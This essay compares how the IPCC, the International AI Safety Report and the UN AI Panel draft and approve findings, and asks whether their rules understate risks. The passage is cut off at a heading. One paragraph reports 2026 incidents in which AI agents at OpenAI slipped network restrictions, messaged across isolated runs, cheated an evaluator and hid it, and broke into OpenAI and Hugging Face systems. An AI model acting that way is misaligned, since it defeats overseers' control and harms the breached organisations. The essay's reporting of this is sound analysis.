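# Caution in International AI Assessments: What the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel Inherit from the IPCC

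## Three assessment bodies and the charge of over-caution

An international scientific assessment is a report for policymakers in which experts judge what existing research shows and state how confident they are in it. The best-known producer of such reports is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Critics have often accused it of over-caution, meaning that it described the dangers of climate change more weakly than the research supported. Many of them blame its procedures, above all the rule that governments must approve the wording of its most widely read documents.

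Two newer bodies now assess artificial intelligence (AI) under rules that differ from the IPCC's. The International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report) gives its chair the final say. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) publishes what its forty members broadly agree on. If the IPCC's procedures made its reports over-cautious, the AI bodies should be less so. If the cause is how scientists write, or how slowly evidence appears, changing the procedures may have helped very little.

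### The three bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and negotiators of the UN climate agreements use its reports as their common account of the science. Volunteer scientists write the reports in three working groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of climate change and adaptation to them, and ways of cutting emissions. The IPCC has completed six rounds of assessment, in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2013–14 and 2021–23, and has also issued special reports on narrower questions, such as the 2018 report on warming of 1.5 °C. A seventh round began in 2023, but its main volumes have not yet been published. Each main volume has a short Summary for Policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line. Much of the argument about over-caution concerns what happens to the science between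 the full volume and this summary.

The AI Safety Report came out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*, 2024). His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, two shorter "Key Updates" in the autumn of 2025, and the second full report in February 2026. It is written for policymakers, primarily those of the countries that met at Bletchley, and its scope is fairly narrow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task. More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the European Union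 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser.

The UN Panel has a more formal origin. In 2024 a temporary advisory group to the UN Secretary-General proposed a scientific panel on AI, and member states took up the idea that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. On 26 August 2025, after negotiations, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers both the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all member states where the Panel presents its findings. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the forty seats, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended forty of them, no more than two of any one nationality,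 and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The Panel writes for every UN member state, and most of these depend on AI systems that they can neither build nor inspect. Its first publication, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out on 1 July 2026, just before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members had three months to produce it, and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They covered far more ground than the AI Safety Report does, including farming, schools, jobs, human rights and the safety of children. Readers who find the text too timid or too bold are therefore judging a first attempt made in a hurry. The Panel had earlier announced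 an "inaugural annual report" for July, and scaled back that promise somewhat by calling the report "preliminary". Its web page for the *Preliminary Report* dates the next annual report to May 2027.

In September 2026 the Panel added a thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident that summer. Between May and July, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) got past network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI. They exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

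Bengio chairs one of the two AI bodies and co-chairs the other, and the UN Panel cites the 2026 AI Safety Report among its sources. Similarities between the two publications may therefore come from shared people and shared reading, and attributing them to the bodies' rules would require further evidence.

### What over-caution means

Here, over-caution means stating a risk or trend more weakly than the available evidence supports. An assessment can do this by giving too low a number, expressing less confidence in a finding than the studies warrant, or wording the finding too vaguely for anyone to act on. Omitting the finding has the same effect if readers assume there is nothing to report.

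In policy, "caution" means something else. A cautious government acts against a danger before it is certain of it, for example by demanding tests before a product goes on sale. Caution in the text of an assessment can lead to less caution of this other kind. Suppose that a group of authors think there is roughly a one in ten chance of a serious accident, but can agree only to write that an accident "cannot be excluded". A minister who reads that phrase has little reason to spend money or political favour on preventing one. The sentence was careful by the standards of a scientific paper, and the policy that follows from it may be reckless. (The link is loose, of course. Governments also ignore strong warnings, and they sometimes act on weak ones.)

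A hedge is over-cautious only if the evidence supports a firmer estimate and the assessors withhold it. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* states that AI is progressively lowering the expertise a person needs to develop and use bioengineered agents, and that the actual extent of this risk remains poorly understood. If the studies leave the extent open, this hedge accurately reports how little is known.

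Authors can also influence how readers interpret a hedge. In the press release for the September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel declined to predict a severe loss of control over AI systems, and it also declined to treat its uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. The second statement adds no new fact about AI, but it rules out reading "we cannot say" as "there is no need to worry".

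That reading does the most harm when evidence arrives late. The UN Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make large decisions about AI, but may get it only after the time to decide has passed. An assessment that understates what limited evidence shows makes the dilemma worse by adding to the delay already caused by research.

### How one could detect it

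Any method for finding over-caution must also be able to find overstatement, because a critic who looks only for understatement will find some in any long document. The IPCC has overstated a risk at least once, when its 2007 report claimed that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. It withdrew the claim in 2010. The UN Panel says it aims to evaluate the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism".

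One method is to compare projections with later outcomes. If an assessment is unbiased, outcomes should be worse than its central projections about as often as they are better, so a single worse outcome shows little. Five independent outcomes that were all worse would be stronger evidence of bias, since unbiased projections would produce that result only about 3 times in 100 (½⁵ = 1/32). Real projections are rarely so independent. Faster warming also means faster sea-level rise, for example, so underestimates of both may reflect a single error. Climate projections also depend on assumptions about future emissions, so a fair comparison has to use the scenario closest to actual emissions.

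The method needs projections specific enough to be proved wrong, which is already a problem in AI. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Over two years, that length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one, a wide range but one that a reader in 2028 could check. The report adds that, if the rate of improvement continues, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that now take human programmers days or weeks. This claim can't be scored because "soon" sets no deadline. The Panel's September brief is even harder to score, since it gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

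A second method compares a draft with the approved text. It suits the IPCC well, since scientists bring a draft summary to the approval session and the session changes it. A researcher can mark each sentence that became weaker or stronger, then check it against the underlying chapter, because some of the weaker sentences will be corrections of a draft that overstated the chapter's findings. The comparison shows only the changes made during the session. It misses sentences that the scientists softened beforehand, or never wrote, because they expected objections there.

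The UN Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so there is no government-approved text to compare. If the members released their drafts, comparing them could still show how the members compromised with one another. The September brief comes closest to allowing this. The UN Panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updated versions at the same link with the earlier ones listed, so outsiders will be able to see whether the language about loss of control becomes stronger or weaker.

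The remaining method is to compare a report with the evidence available when its authors wrote it. This comes closest to the definition because it holds the authors responsible only for what they could have known. An assessment that does badly against the later outcome can still do well by this method if the whole field underestimated the problem and the authors reported the field's views accurately. Authors may also understate the available evidence and escape notice because events happened to turn out mildly.

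Somebody still has to decide what the evidence supported, and that is the judgement in dispute. A critic who already believes a risk is large will tend to remember the alarming studies. Fixing a cut-off date helps, and so does choosing the studies before looking at how the report treated them. Even then, people can disagree about what counts as "available" evidence. It may include only journal articles, or also the preprints that researchers post before peer review, or also what a company has disclosed about its own systems. The same report can seem overcautious under one of these definitions and fair under another.

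### The pressures to test

None of the suspected causes of over-caution requires bad faith. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the tension behind several of them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026): governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Other pressures would remain even if no government saw a draft. Seven suspected causes are worth testing against the three bodies' records.

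- Where governments hold a veto over the wording, a delegation that dislikes a finding can refuse its agreement until the authors weaken the sentence.
- Authors who anticipate such a veto may write the weaker sentence in the first place.
- When a large group of authors must agree, the text may settle at the strongest claim that its most doubtful members will accept.
- Scientific norms of restraint may lead researchers to fear a false alarm more than a missed danger, and to play down results that look dramatic.
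- Authors who rely on published evidence describe the world as it was when other people did their research, which understates any risk that has grown since.
- A mandate that excludes a subject keeps the risks of that subject out of the report, however strong the evidence for them.
- Experts who depend on a sponsor for money, staff or reappointment may avoid conclusions that would embarrass it, without anyone asking them to.

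## Who writes, who comments and who decides

Several of these pressures depend on who can change or block a sentence before publication. Experts write the text in all three cases, but governments are involved at different stages. At the IPCC, governments order the report, comment on its drafts and negotiate the summary. For the AI Safety Report, they nominate advisers, whom the chair may overrule. They appointed the members of the UN Panel but have no formal say over what those members write.

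### The IPCC

Governments decide what an IPCC report will cover before anyone drafts it. The rules are in the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), known as Appendix A. A scoping meeting produces a draft outline. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers nominate people for this meeting, and the officers of the relevant working group choose among the nominees. The plenary, in which all member governments sit, then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

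The outline gives governments their first chance to keep a subject out. *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck's study drawing on plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, reports that some delegates have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main drivers of climate change. But the outline contains only chapter titles and indicative bullet points, so authors keep a good deal of freedom in how they treat each topic.

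Governments can also delay the work. In *Aspiring to consensus*, a talk he gave as the IPCC's chair, Skea (2025) reported that governments had agreed on outlines for the three main volumes of the seventh round but, after three plenary sessions, not on a schedule. While such a dispute lasts, policymakers have to rely on the previous assessment and its older evidence.

Governments have less control over the choice of authors. They and the observer organisations nominate candidates, but the working group's officers make the selection and may add experts whose publications they know. The officers have to aim for a mix of scientific views, regions and genders, and of newcomers and veterans. The chosen Lead Authors write the chapters and, under the IPCC's Appendix A, must record any scientifically valid view, even if it can't be reconciled with the consensus. A minority that sees a larger danger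 than its colleagues do therefore has a claim to some space in the chapter.

The chapters go through two rounds of review. Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second draft and the first version of the Summary for Policymakers. After the authors revise the summary, governments send one more round of written comments before the approval session. Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who check that the authors consider every substantive comment, but the authors remain responsible for the text.

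Authors also learn from governments' comments which sentences will cause trouble. De Pryck reports that this can lead to self-censorship, though authors may instead keep a sentence and defend it in the session. Researchers can check some of this because the IPCC publishes the review drafts, the comments and the authors' replies once a report is final. They can look for softening between drafts as well as during the session.

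Governments endorse the finished documents at three levels of scrutiny, which Appendix A calls approval, adoption and acceptance. Approval means line-by-line agreement and is required for the Summary for Policymakers. Adoption applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the findings of the three working groups. Delegates go through it section by section, roughly a page or less at a time. Acceptance applies to the full volumes, which are too long and technical to review this way. By accepting a volume, governments agree that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject, and they leave the content of the chapters to the Lead Authors. The cover must state that governments accepted the report but did not approve it in detail.

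A strong finding can therefore be dropped from the summary but remain in the chapter, though it may be changed there. Apart from grammar and minor editing, authors may alter an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary. They must list these changes in writing, so outsiders can at least check whether the negotiated summary has weakened the chapter.

Formally, no single government can veto the summary. In its *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, the IPCC (2013) asks delegates to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail, they explain their differing views, which the IPCC records on request. Scientific disagreements go in the document itself, as in 2007, when a footnote recorded that Austria rejected a sentence on nuclear power. Disagreements about policy or procedure go in the session report.

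In practice, an objector has more power than the written rule gives. In De Pryck's account of a session, the authors sit on a podium and answer requests for changes. If a few delegations remain unhappy with a sentence, the chair may send them to a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, the chair sets up a "contact group", a formal side meeting led by two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the plenary, where it stands once nobody asks to speak against it.

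If the talks fail, delegates can record the disagreement or agree to delete the sentence. They generally don't want the summary to name their country as the objector, and prefer a note in the minutes. A persistent delegation can therefore use up time needed for the rest of the document, in a session that usually lasts a week. The other delegations may find it easier to accept a small change in wording. This bargaining power is most of what critics call a "veto".

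The authors have bargaining power too. Appendix A requires only that the session consult the coordinating authors to make sure that the summary matches the full report. A 2021 IPCC factsheet goes further by presenting the authors' participation as a guarantee that any change is scientifically sound and consistent with the report. De Pryck explains that delegates take the authors' objections seriously because changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The philosopher John Broome, who served as a Lead Author, recalls that when governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the fifth round's Synthesis Report, the authors threatened to resign and the delegates became more cooperative.

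The test of consistency works better against overstatement than against over-caution. If a delegation wants "likely" where the chapter supports only "possible", the authors can reply that their evidence does not go that far. But if a delegation wants to weaken "likely" to "possible", the new sentence is still true, since anything likely is also possible. The authors can object only that it leaves out what they know, and an author who is tired and under pressure to compromise may accept it.

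Critics also can't easily get an understated risk corrected after publication. In 2011, after the mistake about the Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors. It covers errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, but not new evidence or differences of opinion. Most complaints about over-caution concern judgement, so critics have to wait for the next report.

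### The AI Safety Report

When it announced the rules for the AI Safety Report, the UK government named the IPCC as an example of the good practice behind them, but the rules differ sharply from the IPCC's on who decides. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures from February of that year, gives the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the report. He makes the final decision on its scope, the membership of the writing group and its content, including the wording of the final version. He also appoints the senior advisers. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not agree an outline in plenary beforehand or hold a session to approve the text afterwards.

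Governments take part through their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel. The Panel comments on drafts and meets at least twice for each report, with the report's chair presiding. Its members are experts or officials, depending on the country. On the list the UK government published in July 2025, more than half of the members worked for a government or an international body. The US nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, Brazil's was a university professor and Japan's was a Sony executive. The UN's nominee, Amandeep Gill, now also coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

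Under the principles, the chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisers to a consensus on any dispute. If that fails, the chair decides. The advisers then receive a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair of the AI Safety Report can therefore settle the wording of a sentence over an adviser's objection, whereas an objection at the IPCC can hold up a sentence until somebody finds a way round it.

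Under the principles, only the advisers, most of them government nominees, have the right to a footnote. A writer who finds a passage too cautious has to persuade the chair. Another principle offers some protection by requiring the report to acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees.

The sponsor also has staff close to the text, because the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) has hosted the secretariat from the beginning. The secretariat organises meetings, collects the advisers' comments, coordinates the edits that follow and advises the chair on the choice of writers, but it has no decision-making power. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a long-term international home for the report.

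The 2024 principles set looser rules on evidence than the IPCC does. IPCC authors should give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may use reports from governments, companies and research institutions if they check the quality, but not blogs or social media. The 2024 principles allow some sources without peer review because the field moves so fast, but these should be of high quality. The difference matters a good deal in AI because companies often publish results about their own systems in blog posts.

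These rules covered only the first report, in its interim and full versions. The UK was supposed to review them before any further report, but does not appear to have published a revised set. The change log on the UK government page for the principles lists one change after February 2024, the new list of advisers in July 2025.

In the second edition itself, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the independent writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion over its content". They also repeat that the chair has ultimate responsibility, and describe the Expert Advisory Panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". The simplest reading is that nothing important changed and the chair could still settle a dispute. But "jointly" could also mean that more than thirty writers had to agree among themselves, which would bring back some of the pressure that a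 single decision-maker removes. The edition does not explain how disagreements between the chair and the writers were settled.

Its account of the review is clearer. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of civil society and industry, and the writers took up comments "where appropriate". The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the firms that build the leading systems could comment on how the report described the risks of those systems. Like the governments, they could not insist on changes. The review is less open than the IPCC's because the principles don't require anyone to publish drafts or comments, so outsiders can't see what the companies asked for.

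The 2026 edition does not list the United States among the countries that nominated an adviser, but the report was still published.

### The UN Panel

The UN General Assembly decided who may serve on the UN Panel and what it must deliver. The forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one summary report a year, and thematic briefs when they see a need. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Members may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. They must disclose conflicts of interest as candidates and throughout their term, and no more than two may share an employer or other affiliation.

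The resolution has no rules on who writes the first draft, who outside the Panel reviews it, or how members agree on the text, including whether they vote and what a member who disagrees can do. It mentions drafting and reviewing only as activities that candidates must commit to.

Tony Oweke, who took part in the negotiations, explains the gap in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that could pass. The bloc of developing countries wanted a limited link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. Countries of the global North opposed any channel that might allow government influence. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules of procedure without guidance from governments, whereas at the IPCC the plenary of governments makes the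 rules.

No UN body reviews the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the Panel states on its FAQ page that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. The *Preliminary Report* says that the Panel's members had full discretion over the content, and it describes the text as a "broad consensus" among them. The resolution does not set that standard, so the members presumably chose it. They could choose a stricter or looser one for the 2027 annual report.

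Governments still have some influence over the Panel, most of it before the members start writing or after they finish. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, though two Americans sit on the Panel. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs report on the Panel's work to the General Assembly and hear its views. The Assembly may decide whether and how the Panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Although governments can't change the text, a member who wants the Panel to continue has a reason not to alarm or annoy too many of them that year.

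Governments in the UN General Assembly also limited the Panel to the non-military domain, so its reports cannot assess the risks of AI in weapons or military command. The IPCC's governments argue over an outline for each new report, and an author can sometimes work around a missing heading, but the Panel's members cannot work around this exclusion.

Technology company employees help write the UN Panel's report, whereas industry reviewers only comment on the AI Safety Report. Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology firm. The disclosure rule requires members to tell the UN about such interests, but it does not require them to stay out of discussions about their employer's products.

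### Neutral on policy

All three bodies must avoid giving policy advice. The IPCC requires its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", but lets them deal objectively with the scientific, technical and socio-economic factors relevant to particular policies. Under the 2024 principles, the AI Safety Report must be neutral on policy issues and make no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues put this a little more narrowly in the 2026 edition, writing that it makes no "specific" recommendations. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

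None of this requires anyone to understate a risk. The finding "This dam is likely to fail within ten years" leaves open whether the owner should repair the dam, drain it or move the village. But the line between a finding and a recommendation is easy to dispute when the finding makes one policy look much better than the others. According to De Pryck, "policy prescriptiveness" is one of the standard objections in IPCC approval sessions, along with objections about clarity, accuracy and balance. A delegation that dislikes a finding can present its objection as a defence of neutrality.

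The AI bodies have kept the rule but have no session in which a government could use it in this way. For example, the executive summary of the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* states that closing the gaps it describes "requires sustained investment in Member State capacity" to shape, evaluate and deploy AI. An IPCC delegation could well have challenged that sentence as a recommendation to spend money, but only the UN Panel's own members had to agree to it.

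### The three procedures compared

| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Governments agree an outline for each report | The chair decides | The General Assembly excludes military AI; members choose within the rest |
| Authors | Working group officers choose, partly from governments' nominations | The chair chooses | The General Assembly appoints, on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
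| Comments on drafts | Experts, then governments and experts | Specialists, nominated advisers, senior advisers, industry, civil society | No set procedure; members may consult outside experts |
| Final wording | Governments and authors for the summary; authors for the chapters | The chair under the 2024 principles; the writing team "jointly", under the chair, in 2026 | The forty members |
| Options for an objector | Hold up a summary sentence, or have the objection recorded | Advisers may ask for a footnote or appendix | None set out in the resolution |
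| Publication of drafts and comments | Yes, after the report is final | Not required | Not required |
| Policy | Neutral | Neutral, no recommendations | Relevant but non-prescriptive |

A toy calculation shows why the number of people who must agree could matter. Suppose that each party accepts a certain sentence with probability 0.99, that the parties decide independently, and that one refusal is enough to kill the sentence. With *n* parties it then passes with probability 0.99ⁿ:

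- 195 governments: 0.99¹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.14, or about 14%
- forty experts: 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, or about 67%
- one chair: 99%

For 195 governments to do as well as the single chair, each would have to accept the sentence with a probability of about 0.99995.

Most of the effect comes from assuming that a single objection blocks the sentence. If blocking it takes three objections, forty experts approve it about 99% of the time, the same as the chair, and 195 governments approve it about 69% of the time. How the rule treats a lone objector can therefore matter more than the size of the group. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so a rule that often blocks a justified warning will block an exaggerated one just as often.

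Unlike in this model, governments in real sessions do not decide independently. Allies tend to raise the same objection, and most delegations stay silent on most sentences. De Pryck notes that a small group of countries generally dominates the discussion. If only ten delegations would consider objecting to a sentence, it would pass about 90% of the time even under the strict rule. The probability of an objection also varies with the subject. Hardly any delegation disputes a measured temperature, but a sentence about which countries caused the warming may have several determined opponents. A chair also decides less independently than the model assumes, because he reads the comments and needs the commenters' goodwill for the next edition.

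The model also treats a sentence as fixed, but participants in a real dispute usually rewrite it. In an invented example, the sentence is "AI agents are likely to cause a power cut in a major city before 2030." The evidence supports "likely", but somebody wants "could" instead.

If a body with the IPCC's rules assessed AI, a government might first object to the word "likely" in its written comments. The authors would check their chapter and keep the word. In the approval session the delegation would object again, and the chair would ask it to meet separately with the authors. If the authors refused to change the word, the sentence might stay with a recorded objection or be dropped from the summary. If they accepted "could", which doesn't contradict the chapter, the summary would be over-cautious even though everyone had followed the rules.

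For the AI Safety Report, the same government's nominee reads a draft and asks for "could" instead of "likely". The chair looks for wording that all the advisers can accept and, if there is none, decides himself. If he keeps "likely", the nominee may ask for a footnote. But the chair may prefer "could" himself, and then his caution alone is enough to make the sentence as weak as the one from the approval session.

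A government has no right to see the UN Panel's draft, so an objection to "likely" would have to come from one of the forty members. The others can keep the word and still claim a broad consensus, or change it to "could" so that everyone agrees. The General Assembly's resolution does not specify which they should do, and it does not give an overruled member the right to dissent in a footnote.

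## The view that government approval is the main cause

Many critics of the IPCC trace its over-caution to the week in which governments approve the summary. They say the chapters state the dangers about as strongly as the research allows, and delegates then weaken the summary as they go through it line by line. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report on cutting emissions, makes this case from experience in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Several, perhaps most, of the delegates who worked on the summary of his chapter were negotiators in the UN climate talks. The IPCC was asking them to approve a critical review of research in which they had a stake, which Stavins called an "irreconcilable conflict of interest".

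Government approval could weaken a summary during the approval session, when delegates change the text, or beforehand, if authors weaken it themselves because they expect objections. Reporters and researchers can observe much of the session, but there is less evidence about what authors do beforehand because it happens in drafting meetings and in their private judgements.

### During the session and before it

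For her study *The Politics of Approval*, Hannah Hughes observed approval sessions in the IPCC's sixth round and interviewed people involved. She describes how both chairs and delegations use time to their advantage. Experienced chairs let delegates talk at first, then use the approaching deadline to hurry them. A delegation that wants delay can reopen passages already approved. It can also stay away from a huddle and then reject the result in plenary, as Saudi Arabia did in 1995. By the last night, deleting a disputed passage may be the only way to finish.

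Delegates can also soften a finding by changing a single word. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the IPCC's statement that human emissions of greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the observed warming, partly by proposing to drop "very". In the report's calibrated language, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, and "likely" meant one above 66%. Dropping "very" would therefore have allowed up to about a one in three chance that the finding was wrong, instead of one in ten. The approved summary kept "very likely".

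Another attempt that year may have succeeded. Newspapers reported that a lead author walked out of the session on the effects of climate change after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the stated certainty of a finding, though Hughes notes that accounts differ. By 2022 Saudi Arabia was seeking other changes in wording. In that year's session on cutting emissions, Hughes counts seven recorded attempts to add "unabated" to sentences about reducing emissions, which would leave room for burning fossil fuels if the carbon is captured.

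Authors know from governments' written comments which objections to expect, and they have about two weeks after the last round to redraft the summary. The co-chairs, the scientists who lead each working group, also choose the drafting team partly for its ability to explain and defend the text to delegates. According to Hughes, authors respond by selecting their key messages carefully and preparing arguments for them. This could make a summary bolder, since well-prepared authors concede less. It could also make the summary weaker, because a team that has to choose thirty pages from more than a thousand can leave out a well-supported finding because it would take a whole night to defend, and nobody outside the team would know.

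### Berlin, April 2014

The best-documented dispute took place in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014, when delegates from 107 governments met to approve the summary on cutting emissions. *Summary of the Twelfth Session of Working Group III* (Gutiérrez, Kosolapova and colleagues, 2014) records the debate for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks.

The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed how much each group emitted. Gwynne Taraska compared a leaked draft with the approved summary for the Center for American Progress, a US think tank. One graph missing from the approved summary showed that upper-middle-income countries, which included China and Brazil, drove the steep rise in global emissions between 2000 and 2010. By 2010 they emitted almost as much as the high-income countries. Another missing graph showed emissions per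 person. The median in high-income countries was 13 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year (in CO₂ equivalent), about nine times the 1.4 tonnes in low-income countries.

Governments were then preparing the climate agreement they would adopt in Paris in 2015. The UN climate convention of 1992 had divided countries into developed and developing, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set binding targets only for developed countries. Many developing countries wanted to keep that division. As Taraska explains, they may have feared that a chart sorted by income would help the older industrial countries shift some of their responsibility to places such as China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

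The session sent the dispute to a contact group, which met over three days. The authors explained that researchers widely use income and that, of the indicators they had assessed, it was the most important determinant of emissions. They also said that four groups best captured the differences between countries. Opponents replied that many other variables mattered, that the World Bank's categories were irrelevant to climate change, and that classifying countries by their income at a single date biased the results.

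The complaint about dates had some merit. A poor country that industrialises quickly moves into a higher income group, so classifying countries by their income at a late date tends to put those whose emissions have grown fast into the higher groups. *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report* (Raman, 2014) quotes a related Saudi statement that some countries change groups over time and that fixing them in one "risks introducing significant distortions". A footnote could have warned readers about this.

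But the opponents also rejected changes that would have made the groups less conspicuous. Some countries proposed a footnote saying that the groups had no meaning outside the report, but others called it insufficient. On the last day, the authors offered to remove the word "income" from the section, except in one footnote on method, and to use four groups that largely matched the old ones. Several countries still refused. Opponents had openly called the issue highly political, because policymakers would use the summary in the climate negotiations.

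On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, told the plenary that the contact group had failed, and proposed deleting the figures. The session removed four of them, three based on income groups and one on regions. It also deleted two paragraphs and part of a third, because the contact group could not agree on replacement wording. One country wanted to keep references to the parts of the full report that contained the missing material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed even this, and the session removed the two references to chapters that used the income groups. The UK, the US, the EU, Mexico, Madagascar and Saint Lucia were among those who expressed concern about the deletions.

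The income groups remained in the chapters and in the Technical Summary, a longer summary that governments accept without negotiating its wording. Saudi Arabia would accept the full report only if its "substantial disagreement" with the income groups was recorded. According to Raman, Qatar, Iraq, Egypt, Venezuela, Malaysia, the Maldives, the Bahamas, India, Syria and Jordan supported the Saudi statement, and Bolivia entered its own reservation. Edenhofer agreed to attach the statements to the session report, and the chapters were left unchanged.

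In the same week, many of the same governments raised the same objection to two kinds of document. The material was removed from the kind they had to approve line by line, but it stayed in the kind they only had to accept as a whole, and the record showed who disagreed. This is strong evidence that the approval rule matters. The rule may not explain all of the difference, since delegations also had less reason to fight over chapters that few ministers would read.

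The section on international cooperation lost even more. Stavins recalled that the plenary reached it at about 10 p.m. on the Friday, and that the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The group deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. More than once, it removed a sentence or an example because one or two countries wanted it out. Stavins did not blame any particular bloc, because nearly all the delegates, from rich and poor countries alike, rejected text that conflicted with their position in the climate talks. In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that doubts about the science were not the reason governments made these cuts.

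For example, one surviving sentence states that the Kyoto Protocol "offers lessons" on participation, implementation, flexibility and environmental effectiveness, but it does not say what those lessons are. A minister has to look in the chapter to find them.

### How the authors judged it

Stavins concluded that the process had gained political credibility at the expense of scientific integrity. He blamed the structure of the process and thought a sound and complete text on international cooperation was unlikely to survive it. He urged the IPCC to direct the public to the Technical Summary and the chapter summaries, which governments comment on but do not approve.

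The co-chairs answered him in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They confirmed that parts of the text had been cut because governments were unlikely to approve all the findings. They also pointed out that the authors had agreed to the approved version, which they called "scientifically credible". This is a fair defence of the sentences that remained, but it does not answer the complaint about omission, since authors can truthfully vouch for every sentence in a summary that leaves out their main results.

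That summer several of the authors continued the argument in the journal *Science*. According to Hughes, they published all the deleted figures there, so the deletion drew attention to the material it was supposed to keep out of view. One of the articles was "Getting serious about categorizing countries", by David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi. *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, 2014) called the grouping of countries "perhaps the single most contentious issue", because of its link to national commitments under the new agreement.

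Edenhofer was less critical than Stavins. In *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), an announcement from PIK, the Potsdam climate institute where he worked, he denied that the document had become a summary by policymakers. He would have liked wider agreement, especially on how well past climate policies had worked, but he thought the main difficulty was the mixing of facts and values, which a change of procedure would not solve. He also warned that the IPCC could lose policy relevance if it found no way to present its assessments of policies in approved summaries. De Pryck, who studied the sessions, similarly concludes that governments take part partly to make the reports more relevant to policy, but that their changes sometimes have the opposite effect.

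### Comparing drafts with approved summaries

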